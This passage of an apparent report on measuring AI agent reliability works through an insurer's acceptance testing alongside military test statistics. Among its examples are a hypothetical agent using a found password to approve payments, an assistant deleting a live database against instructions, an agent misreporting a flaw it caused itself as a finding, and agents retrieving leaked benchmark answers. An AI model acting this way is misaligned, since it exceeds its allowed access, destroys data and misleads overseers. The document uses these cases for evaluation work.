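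Reviewers may also judge a machine's work more harshly than a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed programmers on whether they would accept changes that had already passed automated checks. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written them and 21 were more willing. The survey didn't measure actual decisions, but it is a good reason to hide from reviewers who did the work. The insurer could mix claims handled by the agent with claims handled by its clerks and have experienced adjusters score them all without knowing which are which. That would also show how often the adjusters reject a clerk's work.

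### Forbidden actions

Suppose one agent settles 98.2% of claims correctly and never discloses a customer's records. Another settles 99% correctly but sends someone's medical records to a stranger once in every 1,000 claims. The second has the better success rate, but at 10,000 claims a month it would send medical records to strangers about ten times a month.

Success rates based only on outcomes can even reward forbidden actions. An agent that stops because it lacks a manager's approval leaves a claim unfinished. It would score higher if it broke into the manager's account with a password it found and approved the payment itself, because the claim would be paid on time and in the right amount.

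Reliability figures for weapons can similarly hide serious faults. In 2014 the Navy found deformed latches in the RMS equipment that held up the whole vehicle while sailors worked beside it. If the vehicle had dropped on a sailor, that would count as one mission failure, the same as a broken oil pump.

A separate limit avoids this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. It cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, a failure that no number of successful tasks would have made up for.

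Putting a price on each violation and including it in the average cost of errors works for harms that the insurer can estimate and repay, such as a late payment. It works badly for a leaked medical record, because nobody can take back the leak and the insurer has no right to trade one customer's privacy for faster service to the others.

The list of forbidden actions should be short. If it includes every breach of office procedure, every agent will fail, and managers will start granting exceptions. The insurer should also record attempts that its access controls blocked. These attempts did no harm in the test, but the agent may find a way around the controls later.

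### Fixing the rule before the test

After a test, the supplier can find an excuse for almost every failure, and some of the excuses will be good. The insurer should therefore settle the scoring with the supplier beforehand and try it on a few old claims to find the ambiguities. Its rule might read:

A claim succeeds if it meets the contract's standard and the agent has changed nothing that the claim did not require. Otherwise it fails, with no partial credit. The agent may retry on its own before any money goes out, but the claim fails if the supplier's staff intervene. If the agent hands more claims to a clerk than the contract's 10% limit allows, the excess claims fail. A wrong result is a failure even if a fault in the insurer's own systems caused it, though the scorers record separately who was responsible. The agent fails the whole test if it discloses a customer's records to an outsider,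 changes the bank details of a customer whose claim it is not handling, or uses access that the insurer did not give it.

Two adjusters should score each claim independently, and a third should settle disagreements. If the rule doesn't cover something that happens, they should decide how to count it before they learn the running total. The supplier can calculate other figures, but only the one based on the adjusters' scores determines whether the agent passes.

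Under this rule, the agent with the 1,000 claims scores 90%. It would have failed even at 98%, because it overwrote other customers' bank details.

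## How many trials a threshold needs

The insurer has scoring rules and error limits, but it can test only a sample of the work. An agent that gets 20 invoices right may be excellent or lucky. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for the invoice agent, which breaks even with a clerk at a 3.25% error rate.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the insurer accepts the agent only if it makes no errors on $n$ invoices. If the agent handles each invoice correctly with probability $R$, and errors are independent, the chance of a clean test is $R^n$. For an agent right at the limit, the insurer wants that chance to be no more than $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence it requires:

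$$R^n \le 1-C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

A 3.25% limit means that $R$ is 0.9675. At 95% confidence the formula gives 90.7, so the insurer needs 91 clean invoices.

| Highest acceptable error rate | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 3.25% | 49 | 70 | 91 |
| 1% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
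| 0.01% | 16,094 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the error rate the threshold allows. If the threshold is 3.25%, an agent with exactly that error rate would pass about one time in 20, and a worse agent would pass less often. This doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on what share of the agents on the market are good.

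For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours. With a required mean time between failures of $M$ and the same constant-rate formula as before, the rule for a test of $T$ hours becomes

$$T \ge -M\ln(1-C).$$

At 95% confidence, $T$ is about three times $M$. The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle had a requirement of 43.5 hours, so it would have had to run for 130 hours without a mission failure.

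The Army's Stryker vehicles had to average 1,000 miles between faults that ended a mission. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) analyzes a 2003 data set in which the ambulance version drove 1,967 miles in operational testing without such a fault. That result showed with 95% confidence only that the ambulance averaged at least 657 miles between these faults. To confirm the requirement at the same confidence level, the Army would have needed about 3,000 miles without one.

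Many Pentagon testers have made their tests at least three times as long as the required time between failures. According to *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019), a study from a research institute that works for the test office, this habit carries very high risks that most testers who follow it have not consciously chosen. If a test exactly three times that long allows one failure, a system that just meets the requirement passes 20% of the time, and one twice as reliable fails 44% of the time.

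### Consumer's and producer's risk

The 91-invoice test protects the insurer from bad agents but often rejects good ones. An agent that errs on 1% of invoices, as the clerk does, has a 40% chance of getting through 91 without an error, so it fails about 60% of the time. This 60% chance of rejection is the producer's risk, although the insurer also loses the $9 an invoice that the agent would have saved it.

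Testing more invoices and allowing a few errors reduces this risk. If the test allows up to $c$ errors, the insurer needs enough invoices that

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \le 1-C,$$

where $p$ is the highest acceptable error rate. In each of these tests, an agent at 3.25% passes no more than 5% of the time:

| Errors allowed | Invoices tested | Chance that an agent at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
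| 0 | 91 | 40% |
| 1 | 146 | 57% |
| 3 | 239 | 78% |
| 7 | 405 | 95% |

If establishing the right payment for an invoice costs $20, the largest test costs $8,100. Wrongly rejecting a good agent costs $90,000 a month in lost savings, so the insurer should want the largest test as much as the supplier does. The insurer can also stop the 239-invoice test at the fourth error. An agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong would usually fail after about 40 invoices.

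Even 405 invoices are too few for an agent whose error rate is near the threshold. An agent with an error rate of 2.5% is cheaper than the clerk, but it would pass only about a fifth of the time. A supplier that wants to pass reliably has to build an agent that is much better than the threshold.

The claims contract is more demanding because it sets a separate 98% minimum for each of three kinds of claim. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence needs 149 claims of each kind. An agent that is right on 99% of claims of each kind would pass the whole test about once in 90 attempts. Separate minimums are still worth having, but the insurer needs to use larger samples and allow some errors, or accept lower confidence for each kind.

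### Seventeen holes in 240 helmet shots

A dispute over Army helmets shows how misleading the number of permitted failures can be. The Army originally tested new designs for its Advanced Combat Helmet by firing 20 pistol bullets at four helmets, and a single penetration failed the design. In December 2010 the test office published a new procedure with 240 shots at 48 helmets, which a design could pass with up to 17 penetrations. In June 2012, Representative Louise Slaughter wrote to the Secretary of Defense that the new test posed "an unacceptably high risk".

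Gilmore replied for the test office that both tests met essentially the same "90/90" standard, under which a helmet that let through 10% of shots should have at least a 90% chance of failing. The Pentagon asked the National Academies to review the matter, and the National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) compared the tests across a range of penetration rates. The table gives exact probabilities, which differ slightly from the review's values because those were read off its graphs. The last column is for a compromise the Army adopted in 2012.

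| True share of shots that penetrate | Passes with 0 in 20 | Passes with up to 17 in 240 | Passes the two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 36% | 94% | 31% |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | 2% |

Gilmore was right about the bottom row, where the new test was slightly stricter than the old one. But no manufacturer was making helmets that bad. In the data the National Research Council saw, seven of 12,147 shots had penetrated, or about one in 1,700. A manufacturer could let quality fall until one shot in 20 penetrated, and its helmets would still pass the new test 94% of the time. The committee worried that manufacturers would have little incentive to maintain the quality they had achieved.

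Slaughter was therefore right to worry, but a test's strictness depends on the number of shots as well as the number of penetrations allowed. Allowing 17 penetrations in 24,000 shots would be very strict. Under the old rule, a design that let through one shot in 20 would have passed more than a third of the time, so passing didn't mean that a helmet would stop every bullet.

The new test also had advantages. With 48 helmets, testers could compare sizes and environmental conditions, and they could estimate the penetration rate much more precisely. The Army's compromise kept the 240 shots but split them into two stages. A design had to stop all of the first 22 shots before going on to the other 218, of which up to 17 could penetrate. Helmets as good as those in production would fail the first stage only about 1% of the time.

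The committee recommended controlling the government's risk at a penetration rate far below 10%. New helmets should be at least as hard to penetrate as the ones soldiers already had, because nobody had a medical basis for choosing an acceptable penetration rate.

If the insurer's current agent gets 0.3% of invoices wrong, testing new versions only against the 3.25% limit could repeat the 90/90 mistake. The supplier could switch to a cheaper model with five times the error rate and still have a good chance of passing. Before agreeing to a test, the insurer should work out the chance of passing at several error rates, including its current agent's rate.

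### Choosing the trials

The formulas treat every invoice as a random draw from the same population, but the insurer may also want to know which conditions lead the agent to make errors. It can find out with a designed experiment, which varies several conditions at once in a planned pattern.

Suppose the insurer picks three conditions: clean or poor scans, English or Spanish, and familiar or unfamiliar layouts. These make eight combinations, and the insurer tests 50 invoices of each. It can then compare 200 clean scans with 200 poor ones, and use the same 400 invoices to compare languages and layouts. If it instead tested 100 standard invoices and three more groups of 100, each with one condition changed, each comparison would be between 100 invoices and another 100. The insurer would also miss a problem that occurs only with poor scans in Spanish.

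The Navy had many more conditions to consider when it planned a test of IDECM, a jammer that protects its F/A-18 fighters from radar-guided missiles. According to DOT&E, the planners wanted to compare a new jammer with the old one on two versions of the aircraft, against four threats. The aircraft would fly alone or in pairs, with five combinations of jamming and maneuver. That makes 160 conditions, but the planners had eight sorties with up to eight engagements in each, or at most 64 engagements. Some of the conditions were impossible because the old jammer fitted only one version of the aircraft.

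The planners used a statistical design that picks the most informative runs from the possible ones. They also calculated its *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference as large as the typical random variation between runs, the test had a 97.5% chance of detecting the effect of jamming, but only a 26% chance of detecting a difference between the two aircraft. The crew could change the jamming between engagements, but the aircraft stayed the same for the whole sortie, so for comparing aircraft the test was closer to eight trials than to 64.

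That calculation is useful before a test because it shows which questions testers won't be able to answer from the results. If the Navy had found no difference between the two aircraft, it would have learned very little.

More repetition is not always worth the money. Testers of a chemical detector repeated each condition 16 times in one round and collected 10,000 results. In the next round they repeated each condition six times and collected fewer than 1,000 results, and the effects were still clear. They could shrink the test because they had learned from earlier rounds how much the results varied.

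The planners of an Apache helicopter test misjudged that variation. They varied the type of helicopter, drone support, daylight and the kind of mission, but together these explained only about a fifth of the variation in mission scores. How well the crews understood where the enemy was mattered more, and the planners had not made that a condition of the test. An insurer that varies language and scan quality will make the same mistake if most errors come from amended invoices.

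Measuring an amount instead of recording pass or fail can also shorten a test. In one of DOT&E's examples, a sensor must detect at least 80% of targets. Showing that it beats this requirement by ten percentage points takes 39 runs if testers record only whether it detected the target, but 15 if they record how long detection took. For the IDECM test, DOT&E recommended measuring how far the missile missed by.

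The saving depends on assumptions about how the measurements vary. The helmet committee advised against such a method for the dents that bullets made in helmets, because the existing calculation assumed a normal distribution. It preferred to score each dent as pass or fail and track the exact depths separately. The same caution seems to apply to invoice errors. Most payments will be exactly right and a few will be very wrong, so the average error in dollars is a poor measure of how often the agent picks the wrong shop.

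A more basic problem is that designed experiments assume a system behaves similarly in similar conditions. Wojton and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI. Their example is a system that learns to recognize the edge of a road by the rise of a curb or bank. It works on every test road with a curb or bank but fails on the first road without one. They think testers will first need exploratory experiments to learn what a system bases its decisions on, but they know of no method for deciding how much exploration is enough.

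### Using earlier results

The Air Force's test agency ran the operational test of the AEHF military communications satellites from October 2014 to January 2015. According to DOT&E, it supplemented the results with data from earlier in 2014, taken from joint developmental and operational testing that lasted until the end of September and from special tests in June and July of resistance to jamming and signal disturbance. Such tests need special equipment, and the operators probably have little influence on the results, so there was less reason to repeat them.

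The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Improving Reliability Estimates* says that three National Academies studies urged the Pentagon to use reliability data from every phase of testing. Nearly all published analyses of major weapons still use only data from the last phase, because the system tested then was usually closest to the one troops would get.

The Stryker version that directs artillery fire, for example, had one mission-ending fault in 2,306 miles of operational testing. With 95% confidence, the true average distance between such faults was between 414 and 91,000 miles, a range so wide that it is almost useless. The DOT&E analysis combined developmental and operational data for all the versions, while allowing for differences between the two phases. It estimated that the distance between faults fell by 37% when soldiers took over from the developer's drivers, and it gave much narrower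 ranges for the versions with few faults.

A discount calculated for one system may be badly wrong for another. In operational testing, the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle's time between failures was 70% below the developmental estimate. Wojton and colleagues advise combining data only after checking for differences in the configuration, the operators, the conditions and the rules for scoring failures.

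The weight given to the earlier data can decide the result. Suppose the developer found 5 errors in 500 invoices, and the insurer then finds 2 in 100. If the insurer starts with no opinion about the error rate and uses only its own results, it would estimate a 36% chance that the agent's true error rate is above 3.25%. If it gives each of the developer's invoices a fifth of the weight of its own, that chance falls to 11%. If it gives them equal weight, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

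*Bayesian Methods*, DOT&E's guidance on combining data in this way, says the earlier information must leave enough uncertainty for new results to outweigh it. The insurer should therefore choose how much weight to give the earlier data before running its own test, and also publish the result calculated without them. If the developer used a different model or set of tools, the weight should probably be zero.

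### Repeated runs are not new tasks

An agent can run the same task hundreds of times at very little cost, so a supplier can report thousands of trials. But 12 runs on one invoice reveal much less than one run on each of 12 invoices. If the agent can't read the one invoice's layout, it will probably fail all 12 times.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*. If a test has $N$ tasks with $m$ runs each, the number of independent trials it is worth is

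$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the design effect. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent, and 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails. With $p_i$ as the success rate on task $i$ and $\bar p$ as the average,

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

Only a third of tasks near GPT-5's 50% time horizon had inconsistent results. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on those, $\rho$ is about 0.67. Running 20 such tasks 12 times each would give 240 results, worth only 29 independent ones, and more repeats of the same tasks could never raise that above $N/\rho$, or 30. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but it takes new tasks to show how widely the agent's ability extends.

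Results on different invoices can also be correlated. For the agent that misreads a quarter of all invoices in one month out of 50, $\rho$ is 0.12 if invoices are grouped by month. If the 405 invoices in the largest test all came from a single month, they would provide about as much information as eight invoices from separate months. Using all 10,000 of that month's invoices would barely help.

In 49 months out of 50, a test of this agent would show an error rate of about 0.5%, and the calculated confidence would be meaningless. The insurer can't wait 50 months, but it can include invoices from several years and many billing programs, and change some of the layouts. It should count the separate sources as well as the invoices. If half the sample comes from one large chain of repair shops, the test is effectively much smaller than the number of invoices suggests.

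### An estimate instead of a verdict

With 239 invoices, an agent that makes three errors passes and one that makes four fails. But the evidence about the two is nearly the same. These ranges have a 5% chance of error at each end:

| Result | Best estimate | 90% confidence range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 239 | 1.3% | 0.3% to 3.2% | Pass |
| 4 errors in 239 | 1.7% | 0.6% to 3.8% | Fail |

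A manager who sees only the verdicts would think the agents were very different. The ranges are also more useful than the verdicts for deciding what to do next. Across the first range, the agent would save the insurer between about 15 cents and $11.60 an invoice, so the insurer might start with a few repair shops and keep measuring instead of dismissing its clerks.

DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) makes a similar argument about weapons. It says that calculations based on a single pass/fail test are generally the wrong way to decide how many trials an operational test needs, because the purpose of the test is to learn how performance varies across the conditions of use. Such a calculation doesn't specify the conditions for each trial. If it called for a hundred shots, all of them could be taken at short range, even if crews expected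 to fire mostly at long range.

A single average can fall even when a system performs about as well as before. When the Navy retested a Virginia-class submarine's ability to detect mines, the average seemed to have fallen since the first operational test. A breakdown by type of mine showed that the sonar was performing about as well as before, but the second minefield contained a different mix of mines.

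Reporting a range also makes it harder to claim progress that hasn't happened. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) estimates the growth rate of the Remote Minehunting System's reliability at 0.02, with a range from −0.38 to 0.30, where zero means no improvement. Because the range includes both decline and improvement, the data gave no evidence that reliability had grown.

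People can interpret an estimate to suit themselves. A sales team will quote the bottom of the error range, and a manager who has already promised the savings may decide that 3.8% is acceptable. DOT&E accepts a single pass/fail test when a system must meet a threshold and testers should assume it fails until the results show otherwise. That approach seems right for an agent that is about to work unsupervised. The insurer can fix the rule in advance and still publish the estimate, the range and the breakdown by type of invoice, so that a narrow failure leads to a larger test instead of an argument.

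### Failures too rare to test for

The insurer may tolerate hundreds of small payment errors but require that an agent leak medical records in no more than one in 10,000 claims. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this limit takes 29,956 test claims without a leak. An agent that leaks a tenth as often as the limit allows would still fail that test about a quarter of the time.

The insurer could run 30,000 software trials in parallel over a weekend. It would be harder to find 30,000 realistic claims that differ enough from one another, and to check every message the agent sent. Repeating claims would add runs but hardly improve the evidence. Live claims are more realistic, but at 10,000 a month the trials would take three months, and an agent exactly at the limit would leak about three customers' records in that time.

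Engineers met a more extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this reliability takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than 300 years.

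Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of writing several versions of a program and letting them vote. Two versions that each failed once in 10,000 hours would very rarely fail together, but only if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as the original problem.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed how little a clean record promises about the future. If nobody knows anything about a system's failure rate beforehand, and it runs for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $x$ hours is

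$$\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An agent that has handled 30,000 claims without a leak, which is three months' work for the insurer, has about a one-in-five chance of going the next year without one.

Those odds can improve with good evidence from elsewhere, such as a proof that part of a program is correct or a long record with a very similar system. Testers can also concentrate on cases likely to cause a leak, such as two customers with the same name. This finds faults quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they will occur in ordinary work, because nobody knows exactly how common such cases are or what other kinds the testers haven't thought of.

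Making the harm impossible is usually easier than proving that it is rare. If the agent can open only the file it is working on and can send messages only to the address in that file, the insurer needs to show that these access controls work, rather than run 30,000 claims to learn whether the agent confuses customers. The controls are much simpler than the agent, and engineers can inspect them line by line.

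## How well agents' test results predict their performance in use

In almost four out of ten of the test office's entries for fiscal years 2014 and 2015, an operational test found a significant problem that nobody had known about. A similar figure for AI agents would require each agent's result in its developer's tests and its score on a random sample of its real work, with the same configuration and scoring rules. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for any sizable group of agents.

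The available evidence is less direct. It mostly suggests that a good test score is a weaker sign of good performance in use than it seems. But some of the tests were faulty, and most of the results come from models older than those of late 2026.

### Repeating a test under different conditions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline's simulated customers. GAIA consists of 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code.

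Benchmark scores usually come from one run of each task. The Princeton team ran each task five times. It also tried five rewordings of the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed formats in ways that should not matter, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00". After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model searched the record for broken rules. The team turned the results into twelve metrics:

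| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
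| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

Outcome consistency is the easiest to work out by hand. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, the task scores

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2,$$

and the metric is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the results are all the same, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ.

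Suppose the insurer runs ten claims five times each. The agent gets six claims right every time and one wrong every time. It gets two more right in four runs out of five, and the last one in three out of five. Its accuracy is 41 out of 50, or 82%, and its consistency is

$$\frac{7(1)+2(0.36)+1(0.04)}{10} \approx 0.78.$$

An agent that got every claim wrong every time would score a perfect 1, so the metric means little without the accuracy figure beside it. Using only five runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. A task on which the agent has even odds should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so it scores 0.2 on average. The team's first formula had a worse fault, which four readers noticed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that it gave zero to any task with mixed results. Under that formula, the ten claims would have scored 0.7.

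Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, an average of the first three groups in the table, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some still did worse when their instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

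The trends in accuracy and reliability differ partly because the two measures are scaled differently. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on it, so that third has little room to rise. A small rise in the reliability score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a small improvement in practice.

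The confidence figures are more worrying than the overall score. The combined predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would therefore get a score equal to its accuracy. The three most accurate agents on the tracker succeed 79% to 80% of the time and score 0.80 or 0.81, so their confidence ratings are hardly better than reporting 100% every time. They would have scored at least 0.83 if they had reported 80% confidence after every task.

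This matters to the insurer because its contract lets the agent pass 10% of claims to a clerk. If an agent gets 90% of claims right and knows which ones it got wrong, it can hand over those claims and make no errors on the rest. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it will still get 10% of the remaining claims wrong. The most accurate agent on the tracker was more confident about a task it got right than one it got wrong only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the agent with the best reliability score, the figure was 75%.

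In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton researchers had not yet published scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so it is unclear whether the slow trend continued.

The study was also itself a test, with one software setup per benchmark and no real customers. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given warning of real failures, such as the Replit assistant that deleted a live database and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. That is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards. The study shows that one run in one set of conditions is a poor summary of an agent, but it doesn't measure how much worse the agent does in real use.

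### Real projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gets closer to real work by testing agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

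When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, but that covered only the 218 projects that the evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. The published ranking has no scores for Fable 5's successors or for GPT-6 Astra.

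The rise is large even allowing for chance. If the projects were a random sample, 38 successes in 240 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 12% to 21%. But better models don't account for all of the rise. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. Fable 5 could spend $150, and it worked with a second agent that criticized each draft until it found the draft acceptable or the money ran out. How much of the improvement came from the model doesn't matter to a buyer who can afford the same arrangement.

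An agent's result on one test can be a poor predictor of its result on another, as METR's time horizons and the index show. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, but it succeeded on only 4.2% of the freelance projects, which took people about as long. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, so the length of a job is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it.

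The index falls short of an operational test because it excludes work that requires talking to clients, including customer service, and so leaves out much of what a claims agent would do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, and that even a high score would not mean agents could take over the whole profession.

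Epoch AI tested newer models as agents on its own work, scoring them against the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was studying.

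OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near-perfect scores for the model on two other tests, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Those scores may be accurate, but planning an experiment and designing a chart are different tasks from solving equations. The case is therefore more like the P-8A, whose excellent altitude performance did not show whether it could find submarines, than like the Marine vehicle that broke down more often than expected.

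Hong's follow-up in November found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short. This evidence is some of the most current available, but it is limited. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks, all from one organization, whose staff were judging whether AI could replace them. The average also excludes a simple chart task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

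### Programmers with and without AI

METR has run two randomized trials of AI tools in real software work. In both, programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The first trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the developers had substantially overestimated how much the tools would help.

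METR (2026) reports on the second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI was now saving time, although both ranges include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the figures probably understate the saving. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

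Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts the time for the submitted tasks by 10% but would cut it by 50% for the ones held back. If the held-back tasks are a third of the work, the measured saving is 10% but the true saving is 23%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, offers some support for this explanation. It found a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to help substantially. The developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI was useful, and they had a reason to leave those tasks out.

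The trial that found a 19% slowdown measured how long experts took with a model's help, whereas coding benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a problem. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. A model can solve plenty of problems and still slow down someone who knows the code well, because that person has to explain the task, wait, and check the answer. Part of the reason is that code can pass automated tests and still be code that maintainers would not accept, as a METR study found. The trials are good evidence that a test of the agent alone doesn't predict what a person and an agent will achieve together, though neither trial covers the models of late 2026.

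### How companies limit their agents

Companies that use agents often assume the agents will make mistakes. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), bases its main results on the 86 survey responses about systems that were in use or in a pilot.

Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. One agent investigated faults in live software but could only write reports, which engineers then acted on. Some agents worked on a copy of the system until their changes passed a set of checks, and others had the same access rights as the employee using them. About half the agents mainly served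 the company's own staff, who were more likely to notice a mistake and less likely to suffer from it.

The study calls reliability the main obstacle to development. In its survey, 38% of respondents put "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance. That category also includes robustness and the ability to handle more work, so the share worried mainly about reliability was probably smaller. The interviews are more convincing. Teams described test sets that missed many situations, errors that became more frequent as tasks grew more complex, and trouble connecting agents to old systems. Weapons testers encountered a similar integration problem with the Pentagon's biometric database.

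Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. They compared versions of their agent on live users or asked experts for their opinions. Direct comparisons between test results and performance in use are scarce partly because most of these teams had no test score to compare. Results from use can also come late. A team whose agent helped clinicians get insurance approvals learned about some errors only through financial losses or delays for patients.

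The sample leaves out agents that never reached a pilot, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts. Companies may also have loosened their limits since 2025. But the findings give an insurer reason for caution when it hears how well agents are working at other companies, because most of those agents probably have a person checking them every few steps.

### When the test itself is wrong

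If an agent does better or worse at work than its score suggested, the score may simply have been wrong. Benchmarks have erred in both directions:

| Test | Fault | Scores were |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Errors in 24 of 50 tasks | Too low |
| CORE-Bench | Weak software around the model, and grading errors | Too low |
| GAIA | Agents could find the answers | Too high |
| Remote Labor Index, automated judge | Judge accepted poor work | Two to three times too high |

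Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 τ-bench tasks from their main results because the answer key was wrong or the instructions were ambiguous, then compared the scores with and without them. Without these tasks, accuracy rose markedly, and most agents scored higher on predictability and safety. Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence had come from the answer key, which marked them wrong when they were sure of a correct answer. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the agents' inconsistency seems to be real.

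CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code and data. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, than in the setup Princeton had been using. After also correcting a few grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved. Anyone who relied on the old score to decide on deployment would have rejected a capable agent.

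GAIA had the opposite fault. Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that many had gone straight to a website with a copy of them. The team has since blocked these routes. Being able to find leaked answers doesn't help an agent working for a company whose claims have no published answers.

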